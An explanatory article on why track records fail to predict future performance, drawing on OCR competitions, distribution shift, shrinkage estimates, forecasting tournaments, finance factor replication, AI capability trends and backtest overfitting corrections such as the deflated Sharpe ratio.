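# Why past performance may not predict future performance: inflated records, changing conditions and testing under distribution shift

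## What a past record measures, and what using it to predict assumes

People usually choose a trading strategy, a forecaster or an AI model mainly on its record, which is its measured past performance, real or simulated. Later performance often falls short of the record, and researchers in finance, econometrics, machine learning and safety engineering have studied why. Some records were inflated from the start by luck or faulty testing, while others were accurate when measured but conditions then changed.

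In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau held a competition to test how well machines could read hand-printed characters. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues report in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (1992) that NIST sent entrants a disc of more than 300,000 character images, taken from forms that 2,100 Census field workers had filled in. The test disc, sent later, held characters that 500 high-school students had written during class. Many entrants trained their systems on the Census characters and checked them on a portion they had kept back. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates below 1% on such portions but did much worse on the official test. About half the systems misread 5% or more of the students' digits. A person who classified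 10,000 of those digits, at about two a second, got only 1.6% wrong, so the digits were legible enough.

NIST then trained a simple classifier separately on each group's writing and tested each version on writers from both groups whose characters had not been used in training.

| Characters | Training writers | Error on Census workers | Error on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
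| Digits | Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Capitals | Census workers | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Capitals | Students | 19.3% | 16.5% |

Classifiers trained on the students' digits coped with both groups, but those trained on the other group's digits had trouble with the students', which were more varied. The students crossed their sevens far more often, for instance, and Kodak cut its test error from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to its training data. With capitals, classifiers trained on either group's writing did poorly on the other's. The cause is less certain than later retellings suggest. NIST had used an older program to cut the Census forms into single characters, and that program failed more often on characters that touched or overlapped, so it may have left out the hard ones. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore considered it unproven that the type of writer was the cause. Either way,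 the test cases came from a different source than the training cases, and the entrants' own checks did not reveal this.

### The same-distribution assumption

The part of the data that the entrants kept back is called a holdout. Data used to build or choose a system is in-sample, and all other data is out-of-sample. Separately, cases are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The Census holdout and the students' digits were both out-of-sample, but the holdout was in-distribution. Only the students' digits, which were out-of-distribution, could show what would happen with new kinds of writer.

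In finance the usual record is a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done on historical data. An analyst takes a rule, such as buying each January the shares that rose most in the previous year, applies it to decades of prices and adds up the gains and losses. Live performance is what the strategy earns after the analyst has fixed the rule and begun trading it with real money. Investors commonly summarise either kind of performance with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that returns 8% a year when safe government bills pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

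Predicting from any such record requires an assumption that links past cases to future ones. The standard assumption is that both are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. A common way to make a test satisfy this assumption is to shuffle the whole dataset before splitting it. *Distribution Shift* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, treats this as equivalent to the ideal case. Under this assumption, a model's score on held-out test cases is an unbiased estimate of its true performance, provided, as teaching slides from the Austrian institute ISTA specify, that the model was chosen independently of those cases.

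The assumption also gives a margin of error. Davenport and Romberg (2017), in course notes at Georgia Tech, derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. For one fixed classifier and n test cases,

Pr(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 cases. So if a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, its true accuracy lies between about 85.7% and 94.3%, at 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or how complicated it is. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the margin. Picking the best of 100 candidates on the same 1,000 cases widens it to 6.4 points, by the version of the bound in Chan (2020). The inequality is a worst-case bound, and the real uncertainty is much smaller for very accurate systems.

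Trading records have much wider margins of error, because each year provides only one annual return. If annual returns are independent draws from one distribution, the average return over T years has a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the Sharpe ratio a standard error of roughly 1/√T. After ten years that is about 0.32, so a measured ratio of 0.5 is statistically hard to tell from zero. This standard error doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the next ten years will resemble the last.

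None of these guarantees hold once the source of cases changes, and more data from the old source does not restore them. NIST's comparison used 53,449 digits written by Census workers. As independent test cases for one fixed classifier, they would give a Hoeffding margin of about 0.6 points, but that margin would apply only to digits from other Census workers. The error rate on the students' digits was 5.1 points higher than on the Census digits.

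LeCun and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by mixing the two groups. They put 250 of the student writers into a new training set and the other 250 into a new test set, then filled up both sets with Census characters. The resulting dataset, MNIST, was for years the standard test of machine-learning methods. Their statistical methods needed the training and test data to come from the same distribution, and mixing made that true again within the dataset. It could not make it true for a post office or a bank, whose customers are a different mixture of writers.

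The same difficulty arises over time, even when the writers stay the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out that developers train language models on old text and use them on new text, while random splits ignore the dates. They scored two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models separately on questions from different years. Over the years, accuracy rose on questions about news articles and fell on a task of predicting scientific citations, although the models had not changed. A score pooled across years would not show these trends. They also trained small language models on text from single years and found that the models did worse the further the test year was from the training year. Performance fell more when the test year came after the training year than when it came before, and deployed models are always used on text from after their training.

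### Inflation and change

Let B be the record, P the true expected performance under the past conditions, and F the true expected performance under the future ones. Then

B − F = (B − P) + (P − F).

The term B − P is inflation, the amount by which the record exceeds the strategy or model's true performance at the time. The term P − F is change. The identity is trivial arithmetic, but it is useful because it separates two terms that have different causes and need different remedies.

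Suppose a backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, but the strategy's true ratio over those years was 0.9 and will be 0.4 under future conditions. Of the 1.1 drop, 0.6 comes from inflation in the backtest and 0.5 from the change in conditions. A better backtest on the same years could have removed the inflation, but even a perfect one would have shown 0.9, which is still 0.5 above the future ratio.

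Either term can be zero or negative. A rule with no merit, picked because it happened to do well, might have B = 1.5 and P = F = 0, so the whole gap is inflation. NIST's digit classifier is close to the opposite case. It got 98.3% of digits right for Census workers whose writing it had not seen, so B was near P, but only 93.2% right for students. Nearly all of the 5.1-point fall was change. A new source of cases doesn't always lower performance, though. When NIST trained the same classifier on students, its error was 3.8% on other students and 3.5% on Census workers, a difference that could easily be chance. Favourable change can also hide inflation. With B = 1.5, P = 0.9 and F = 1.4, the strategy does almost as well as its backtest because a favourable change of 0.5 offsets most of the 0.6 of inflation.

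Nobody observes P. An investor sees B, and later some months of live returns, which give a noisy estimate of F. A drop from 1.5 to 0.5 could mean that the record was inflated by 1.0 and conditions stayed the same, or equally that the record was accurate and the market changed. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the record was inflated, the strategy's true ratio was always 0.5 and should stay near that. If the market changed, the change may continue and lower the ratio further, or it may reverse. Telling the two apart requires another estimate of P, such as one based on data from the same period that were not used to build or choose the strategy.

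Luck is part of the inflation term. For a single strategy chosen in advance, luck is as likely to lower the record as to raise it, and on average it cancels out. It no longer cancels out when people pick the best of many records.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data on which people built or tested something and the data it meets in use. Machine-learning textbooks sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. Write x for the input, such as an image or a list of symptoms, and y for the correct answer. The probability of meeting the pair can be split in two ways:

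p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Distribution Shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, uses pet photographs as an example. In one place, people photograph dogs mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors; in another, they photograph cats outdoors more often. The correct label for a photo of a cat on a lawn is the same in both places, but a classifier that learned to treat grass as a sign of a dog will get it wrong.

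In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, influenza is rarer in summer but causes the same symptoms as in winter. Suppose a screening rule flags 90% of patients with influenza and 5% of those without. In a winter clinic where half the patients have influenza, the rule classifies 92.5% of patients correctly, and 95% of the people it flags are ill. In summer, when one patient in a hundred has influenza, its accuracy rises to about 95%, but only 15% of the people it flags are ill, which makes it nearly useless for deciding whom to treat.

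Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input has a different correct answer. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives as examples job titles, the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The Pennsylvania notes classify these regional names as covariate shift. Both can be right, because the classification depends on the task. If the system must name a drink from a picture, the correct answer changes with the region. If it must judge whether a customer's review is favourable, an unfamiliar word for the drink is only a new kind of input.

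Actual shifts often combine changes in the inputs with changes in p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. A crossed seven changes the inputs because it is a new way to write the same digit. But if a bare stroke nearly always meant 1 when Census workers wrote it and often meant 7 when students did, p(y | x) changed too.

The classification is useful because each type of shift specifies something that stays the same, which predictions can rely on. Without any limit on what can change, prediction is hopeless. *Arbitrary Distribution Shift*, a 1Cademy study page based on the same textbook, describes an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so all cats are labeled dogs and all dogs cats. A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and no one could detect the change from the inputs alone.

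David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that every inference from experience supposes that the future will resemble the past, and that experience cannot establish this without assuming it. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) illustrates the problem with a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then one day wrings its neck. The chicken's record of being fed was long, accurate and uninflated, but the chicken did not know why the man fed it. Since a record alone cannot justify extrapolating from it, it is useful to ask what would have to stay the same for the record to carry over, and what reason there is to think that it will. These conditions include how people write and how software cuts up the forms for a digit reader, and trading costs and what other investors know for a trading strategy.

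### Four views of the record

People who judge strategies and models by their past performance disagree about how much, and where, it misleads them. One view is that the record can be trusted because, with sound testing, inflation and change are usually small, or at least small enough that the best performer on old data remains a good choice on new data. Another is that the record was inflated, either because people searched through many candidates and kept the winner or because the test included information that nobody would have had at the time. A third is that the record may have been accurate, but the conditions behind it do not last. They may fade gradually or end in a structural break, the economic term for a lasting change in the process that generates the data. A fourth is that the record cannot show the failures that matter, because they are too rare to have appeared in it or occur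 only in situations that the past data did not contain.

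## The case for trusting the record

People who choose a forecaster, a fund or a model by its record rarely believe that the record is exact. They argue that they must choose on some basis, and that the usual alternatives, such as theory, reputation and intuition, predict worse. They add that a choice depends only on how the candidates rank, so if every record is too high by the same amount, the best candidate still has the best record. Image classifiers that score higher on familiar kinds of picture also usually score higher on unfamiliar kinds.

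Political forecasting is a good test of the first argument because researchers have scored many people's forecasts of real events and also know their credentials. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) gathered 89 correlations between forecasters' performance and possible predictors of it from 16 manuscripts. Performance on other questions or in other seasons had correlations between 0.18 and 0.75. Scores on tests of political knowledge had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.20 with accuracy, and level of education had correlations of 0.03 and 0.13 in two seasons of one tournament. The h-index, a measure of how often other academics cite a researcher, had correlations of 0.00 and 0.15. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, those most in demand were more overconfident. Some other predictors did better, such as revising forecasts in small steps, which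 had a correlation of about 0.45 with accuracy even on questions outside the sample. But an organiser learns this, too, by watching people forecast.

A new forecaster has no record, so organisers have to start with other information, such as tests of intelligence and similar traits. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared these tests with past accuracy over two seasons of a later tournament. The tests were useful while there were few results, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results accumulated.

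### How much weight a record should get

There is a standard formula for combining a record with what one would have assumed without it. Suppose that the true performance of the candidates varies around an average with variance τ², and that each record equals the candidate's true performance plus a random error with variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true performance is

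w × observed + (1 − w) × average, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every record towards the average. The weight w is close to 1 when candidates differ a lot and their records are precise, and close to 0 when candidates are similar and most of the variation between records is luck.

If a trading strategy has a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and comes from a population whose true ratios have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then τ² is 0.25. The standard error over T years is roughly 1/√T, so σ² is roughly 1/T. The best estimate of the true ratio is w × 1.0, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2) = 0.56 for a five-year record and 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 for a one-year record.

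| Length of record | Weight w | Estimated true ratio | Chance that the true ratio is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 3 years | 0.43 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 5 years | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 10 years | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.4% |

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, apply the same formula to investment returns and interpret the prior assumption as extra periods of average performance added to the record. In this example it adds four years at a ratio of zero, so five real years at 1.0 become nine years that average 0.56. A strategy with a ratio of 2.0 over a single year has an estimate of only 0.4, so it ranks below one with a ratio of 1.0 over five years.

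By this reasoning, people should expect a drop after a good record even if the testing was sound and the market didn't change. Jensen and colleagues object to critics who treat lower later returns as proof that a finding was false, since the formula predicts a positive but smaller return. In principle, shrinkage also corrects for picking winners. If the assumed average and variance are correct for the whole pool of candidates, the estimate is right on average even for the candidate with the best record. But getting the average and variance right requires knowing about the candidates that people tried and discarded.

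The implied true ratio depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of true ratios. If τ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the five-year record of 1.0 would imply a true ratio of only 0.17. Two investors can therefore agree on everything in the record and still disagree about the true ratio it implies, because one thinks good strategies are common and the other thinks they are very rare.

The basic formula corrects only for random error. If researchers may have selected or adjusted results to make them look better, Jensen and colleagues show that the estimate must be shrunk more and then reduced by a further fixed amount. The formula also does not correct for changing conditions. If conditions are as likely to improve as to worsen, the estimate is still the best one for the future, but its margin of error is wider. If conditions tend to worsen, the estimate is too high.

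### Forecasters who stayed good

Two records for each of many people are enough to estimate w without guessing τ. If skill is stable and the two records are equally long, with independent errors, their correlation across people equals w. If skill changes somewhat, the correlation is lower but still about the right weight for predicting the next year's results, provided that skill keeps changing at the same pace.

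The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, usually months ahead. The project scored them by the squared difference between probability and outcome, and each year it moved roughly the best 2% into teams of "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes its figures from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between performance in one year and the next was 0.65. At that correlation, a forecaster who beat the average one year would be expected to keep about two-thirds of that lead the next.

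If the top 2% of forecasters had been there mainly by luck, most would have regressed towards the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept up their high accuracy two years in a row. However, the project put its best forecasters together in elite teams, and working in teams improved accuracy, so part of their later success may have come from being put on these teams.

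Other figures from the same project are lower. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' end-of-season rankings had correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 with their rankings a season later. When researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, the correlation was 0.75 among 515 forecasters, with only about 21 questions in each half. The samples and scoring methods differ, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly. Forecasters' skill or effort may have changed between seasons, which a random split would hide because it mixes early and late questions. Even the lower figures are well above those for education or academic standing.

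### Extrapolation in the Makridakis competitions

The forecasters in these tournaments used judgement. A different set of competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began around 1980, tested how well people could forecast a series of numbers from its own past. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) explains that in four of the first five, the organisers gave entrants the earlier part of each series and kept the rest as a holdout. The exception was the second competition, M2, in which entrants could revise their forecasts twice as new data arrived.

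For decades, the main lesson of forecasting competitions was that simple extrapolation is hard to beat. One such method, exponential smoothing, forecasts the next value as a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones. In the first M competition, published in 1982, and again in M3 in 2000, such methods did about as well as much more elaborate statistical models. The elaborate models could fit past data more closely, but part of what they fitted was noise.

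M4 and M5 changed this conclusion. The leading M4 entries combined several methods and learned from many series at once, a technique called cross-learning, even though the series covered different periods. Cross-learning was a more obvious choice in M5, which used related series of sales data from the retailer Walmart. Bojer and Meldgaard's *Kaggle’s Forecasting Competitions* reviewed six further contests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, and confirmed that combined models with cross-learning tend to beat methods that treat each series alone. The gains from these more complicated methods still come from past data. The methods extract more from the record, partly by using what happened to similar cases, as shrinkage does.

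M6 was a harder test. It covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. Because their past prices were public, the organisers could not hold back any data for testing, so entrants had to forecast the real future in twelve four-week rounds, beginning in March 2022. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the hundred, ranked by return, and they also chose a portfolio. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of each fifth. Of 163 teams, 23.3% beat that benchmark, 28.8% beat the benchmark portfolio, and 6.7% beat both. Teams' forecasting and investment ranks were only weakly related, with one explaining about a tenth of the variation in the other.

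In the M6 forecasting competition, most teams would have done better to ignore what they had learned from past returns. A shop's sales next month depend on habits and seasons that change little. But if a pattern in past prices reliably showed which shares were about to rise, investors would buy them at once, and their prices would rise before anyone could use the pattern again.

### Published stock-return factors

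Some patterns in finance have nevertheless held up better than the M6 results might suggest. Academics have published hundreds of factors, characteristics that seem to predict returns, such as a low share price relative to a company's book value. They test a factor by measuring the return from buying the shares that rank highest on it and selling short those that rank lowest. Hou, Xue and Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35% of the factors they studied had a statistically significant average return, and concluded that most such findings fail. Jensen and colleagues got much higher rates with 153 factors and data from 93 countries, and show where the differences arise.

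| US factors, with each change added to the previous ones | Share significant |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different construction | 55.6% |
| Leaving out factors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Testing alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Standard correction for testing many factors | 75.6% |
| Shrinkage model in place of that correction | 82.4% |

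The largest changes come in the second and fourth rows. Alpha is a strategy's return minus what it would have earned just from moving with the market. Jensen and colleagues argue that alpha is the right thing to test, because an anomaly is by definition a return that market risk does not explain. That is reasonable, but it answers a somewhat different question from Hou, Xue and Zhang's. The shrinkage model produces a higher rate than the standard correction because it estimates all the factors together, so evidence that one measure of cheapness predicts returns is also evidence that similar measures do. A prior that allows for journals preferring strong results lowers the US rate only slightly, to 81.5%, or to 79.8% with a more cautious version.

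*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) offers a simpler explanation for part of the disagreement. Only about 26% of Hou, Xue and Zhang's strategies had been clearly significant in the original papers, so many of the apparent failures had no clearly significant result to replicate. Two economists rebuilt 319 published characteristics and reproduced nearly all the findings.

Reproducing a result on the same data rules out only mistakes and fragile methods, because an exact copy of the calculation repeats any luck in the original. The international data are better evidence, since most of the original studies used US shares. The replication rate with all 93 countries, weighted by market size, is again 82.4%. Jensen and colleagues also compared each factor's alpha in its original sample with its alpha in later years. Returns fell after publication by somewhat more than their model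 predicted, but factors with higher original alphas generally kept higher ones. A group of factors that the shrinkage model accepted, but the standard correction would have rejected, went on to earn a high risk-adjusted return, which an investor who applied the standard correction would have missed.

Jensen and colleagues have a stake in their findings, because Kelly and Pedersen work at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that the paper discloses may use similar techniques. But the data and code are public, so others can check the steps.

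### A trend in AI progress

An extrapolated trend can hold in one respect and fail in another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its 2026 update *Time Horizon 1.1* that the length of task the best AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research engineering. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months.

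The growth continued and sped up. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the full series was still 196 days, but it was 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The new tasks explain only part of the speed-up, since the old tasks also gave a shorter doubling time from 2024 onwards, 109 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, one that doubles every 109 days about 10-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days about 17-fold.

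A rough calculation shows that the older rate, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. At the older rate, the horizon would have reached about 146 minutes nine months later. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval is so wide because few tasks are hard enough for recent models. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people doing only five of them.

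Someone who had extrapolated the trend would have correctly predicted that models would soon handle much longer tasks, but would have expected it to take longer than it did. People close to the work did not necessarily do better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made just a month earlier "already feel much too conservative". *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's original report had already mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

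Anyone who extrapolates now has to decide how much of the past to use. The full series covers more models but includes years when progress was slower, while the data since 2024 are more relevant but cover few models. A dashboard by Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Projections from these two rates differ by a factor of nearly two after a single year, and it is impossible to tell from past data which rate will apply. The essay on the tenfold rate predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because of how developers divide their spending on computing power. This prediction comes from a theory about what drives the trend and could not have been made by extrapolation alone.

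### Mutual funds, where records persist least

Mutual funds are the usual counterexample to the case for trusting records. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Mark Carhart used data that included funds that had shut down, so failures did not drop out of the sample. He found that fees and a few common factors in share returns explained almost all the persistence in fund performance. The main exception was the continued poor performance of the worst funds.

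*U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues), part of a regular series from the index provider S&P Dow Jones Indices, followed the 334 US funds investing in large companies that were in the top half of their group in 2021. In each of the next four years, 4.5% of them stayed in the top half, fewer than the 6.25% expected if every year were a coin toss. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

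Ganti and colleagues take the five-year result as evidence that outperformance is mostly luck, but their yearly figures don't look like coin tosses. About 196 of the 334 funds were still in the top half in 2022. Only 23 of those remained there in 2023, where coin tosses would have left about 98. After that, most of the survivors stayed. Rankings also reversed over longer periods. Of the funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to December 2022, 49% were in the top quarter over the next three, compared with 6% of those that had started in the top quarter. Luck alone would put about a quarter of each group there, or slightly less because some funds close. Many funds probably held similar kinds of shares, so they did well together until the market turned and then did badly together. An investor choosing in December 2022 would have done best to count a good three-year record against a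 fund, though nobody could have known that at the time.

Defenders of the record reply that persistence depends on how stable a field is and how much people compete in it. Records carried over better in some quieter markets. Among funds that hold high-yield bonds, 47% of the top quarter in the five years to December 2020 were in the top quarter again over the next five, although that group had only 38 funds. The Good Judgment Project allows a closer comparison because it scored some forecasters directly on accuracy and also ran prediction markets on the same kinds of event. Rankings by market earnings had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.18 from one season to the next, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for the forecasters scored on accuracy. Unlike an accuracy score, a trader's profits fall when others become equally accurate, because the price already includes what those others know. Earnings may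 also be a noisier measure of skill.

Makridakis and colleagues discuss Berkshire Hathaway, the company through which Warren Buffett invests. It beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002, but its returns from 2003 to 2022 were not significantly different from the index's. They suggest this happened partly because other investors had copied Buffett's methods and his portfolio had grown very large. Under the assumptions of the Sharpe-ratio example, the shrinkage formula would give a 38-year record a weight of 0.90. An investor using it in 2003 would have treated Buffett's success as almost entirely real, quite possibly correctly, and would still have expected too much.

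## The case that search and leaked information inflate the record

Investors know Buffett's record because it was among the best of many thousands, so luck probably contributed to it. Some critics argue that many impressive backtests reflect no skill at all. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues describe an adviser who writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. A month later he writes only to the 5,120 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have each received ten correct predictions in a row. Their records of his predictions to them are accurate, but they don't know about the letters he sent to everyone else.

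A researcher can produce a record like this without meaning to deceive anyone. One popular trading rule is to hold a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) counts at least five adjustable settings in such a rule: the two averaging periods, the thresholds for buying and selling, and the loss at which to exit the trade. Across thousands of securities, these settings allow billions of possible backtests, and some will look excellent by chance.

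Leakage can inflate a record even if the researcher tested only one strategy. It occurs when a test uses information that nobody had at the time being simulated, such as a company's corrected accounts instead of the ones it first published.

### The best of many strategies without skill

Suppose a researcher tests N strategies on the same y years of data, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios still vary, with a standard error of about 1/√y, so each is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution, divided by √y. The expected best ratio is therefore roughly the average value of the largest of N standard normal draws, divided by √y.

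Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use a standard approximation from the statistics of extreme values. Write Z⁻¹(p) for the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, and define two levels:

a = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and b = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

A single draw exceeds a with probability 1/N, so on average one of the N draws does. When N is large and the draws are independent, the largest of them behaves approximately like a + (b − a)G, where G follows the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maxima. The mean of G is γ ≈ 0.577, so the mean of the largest draw is a + γ(b − a), which equals (1 − γ)a + γb. Dividing by √y gives

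expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ)Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γZ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))] / √y.

For 45 strategies and five years, a is 2.01 and b is 2.40, so the bracket comes to 2.24. Dividing this by the square root of 5, which is also about 2.24, gives an expected best ratio of 1.0, even though no strategy has any skill.

Solving the same equation for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. This is the number of years needed to keep the expected ratio of the best of N worthless strategies at or below a chosen target. It equals (bracket / target)² and is always less than (2 ln N) / target².

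| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year | Expected best ratio, 5 years | Years needed to keep it at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The required length grows slowly with the number of trials, but a computer can run a million backtests in far less time than a market takes to produce another decade of prices. A ratio of 1.0 from a backtest of exactly the minimum length is still no evidence of skill, because luck alone produces that ratio on average.

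The chance that at least one of 45 independent, worthless strategies reaches an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years is about 44%, and it takes about 235 strategies to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is almost guaranteed to find a ratio of 1.0. Their result is that the best of 45 such strategies has a ratio of about 1.0 on average.

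The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and variants of a single rule rarely are. Bailey, Ger and colleagues built a program that searches for a trading rule in random prices, which no rule can predict. Once a month the program buys a simulated share or sells it short, then closes the position after a set number of days or a set loss. In half of the runs, it tried all 55,000 combinations of 22 entry days, 25 holding periods, 50 loss limits and both directions on ten years of simulated daily prices. Over 400 runs, the winning rule's Sharpe ratio clustered around 0.9 on the prices used to choose it and around zero on new random prices. In one run, the ratio was 1.59 on the original prices and −0.18 on the new ones.

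The 55,000 combinations were not independent, since buying on the sixth trading day of the month is nearly the same strategy as buying on the seventh. If they had been, the formula would predict a best ratio of at least 1.3. A best ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a few hundred independent trials at most, although the comparison is rough because the other half of the runs used random settings. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials from how closely the variants' returns move together.

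### Why a holdout may not be enough

The usual protection against this kind of inflation is a holdout, but Bailey and colleagues object to it on several grounds. Price histories are public, so the researcher may already have used the holdout period while designing the strategy. Even a researcher who hasn't will, with experience in finance, remember roughly how markets behaved in those years. Bailey and colleagues also cite a recommendation not to use holdouts with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about twenty years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. And a researcher who holds back the most recent years designs the strategy without the data that are probably most relevant to its future.

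Their last objection is that a holdout test doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried. This matters only if the holdout results influence which strategy the researcher keeps, since a single test on untouched data is unbiased however long the search was. But few people stop after a disappointing result. If a researcher tests 20 worthless strategies on the holdout one after another, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

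A stricter alternative is to test a strategy on data that do not exist yet. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results six months later.

### Correcting for the number of trials

The economist Halbert White published an early general correction in 2000, which he called a reality check. The researcher calculates how much every rule she tried gained over a benchmark in each period. She then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing periods at random from the real one, and adjusts the results so that no rule has a true advantage. The best rule in each artificial history shows how well the luckiest rule does when none has skill. If the real winner did better than 95% of these lucky winners, luck is an unlikely explanation. Each draw takes the results of all the rules for the same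 period, so the method preserves the correlations between rules and she doesn't have to estimate how many trials were independent. But she must have kept the results of every rule, including the ones she abandoned.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, requires less data. It replaces the usual comparison with zero by a comparison with the expected best ratio among worthless strategies. If V is the variance of the measured ratios across the N trials, that benchmark is

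SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γZ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

The deflated ratio is then Φ((SR − SR₀)/s), where SR is the winner's measured ratio, s is its standard error and Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. A value near 1 means the winner's ratio is well above what the search alone would be expected to produce. According to fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a page of software documentation, a user must supply the number of trials, the variance of their ratios, the number of returns and two measures of the shape of the returns. The shape matters because some strategies earn small, steady gains but occasionally suffer a very large loss, which makes their measured ratios less reliable than a normal distribution would suggest.

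If a strategy has a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns and was the only one tried, a comparison with zero gives a probability above 99.9%. If it was the best of 10, the deflated ratio is 0.96, and this falls to 0.79 for the best of 100 and 0.54 for the best of 1,000. These figures assume that V, the variance of the trials' ratios, is 0.2, the value to expect if no trial had any skill. Doubling the standard deviation of the trials' ratios also doubles the benchmark, SR₀. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) plots this effect for different numbers of trials.

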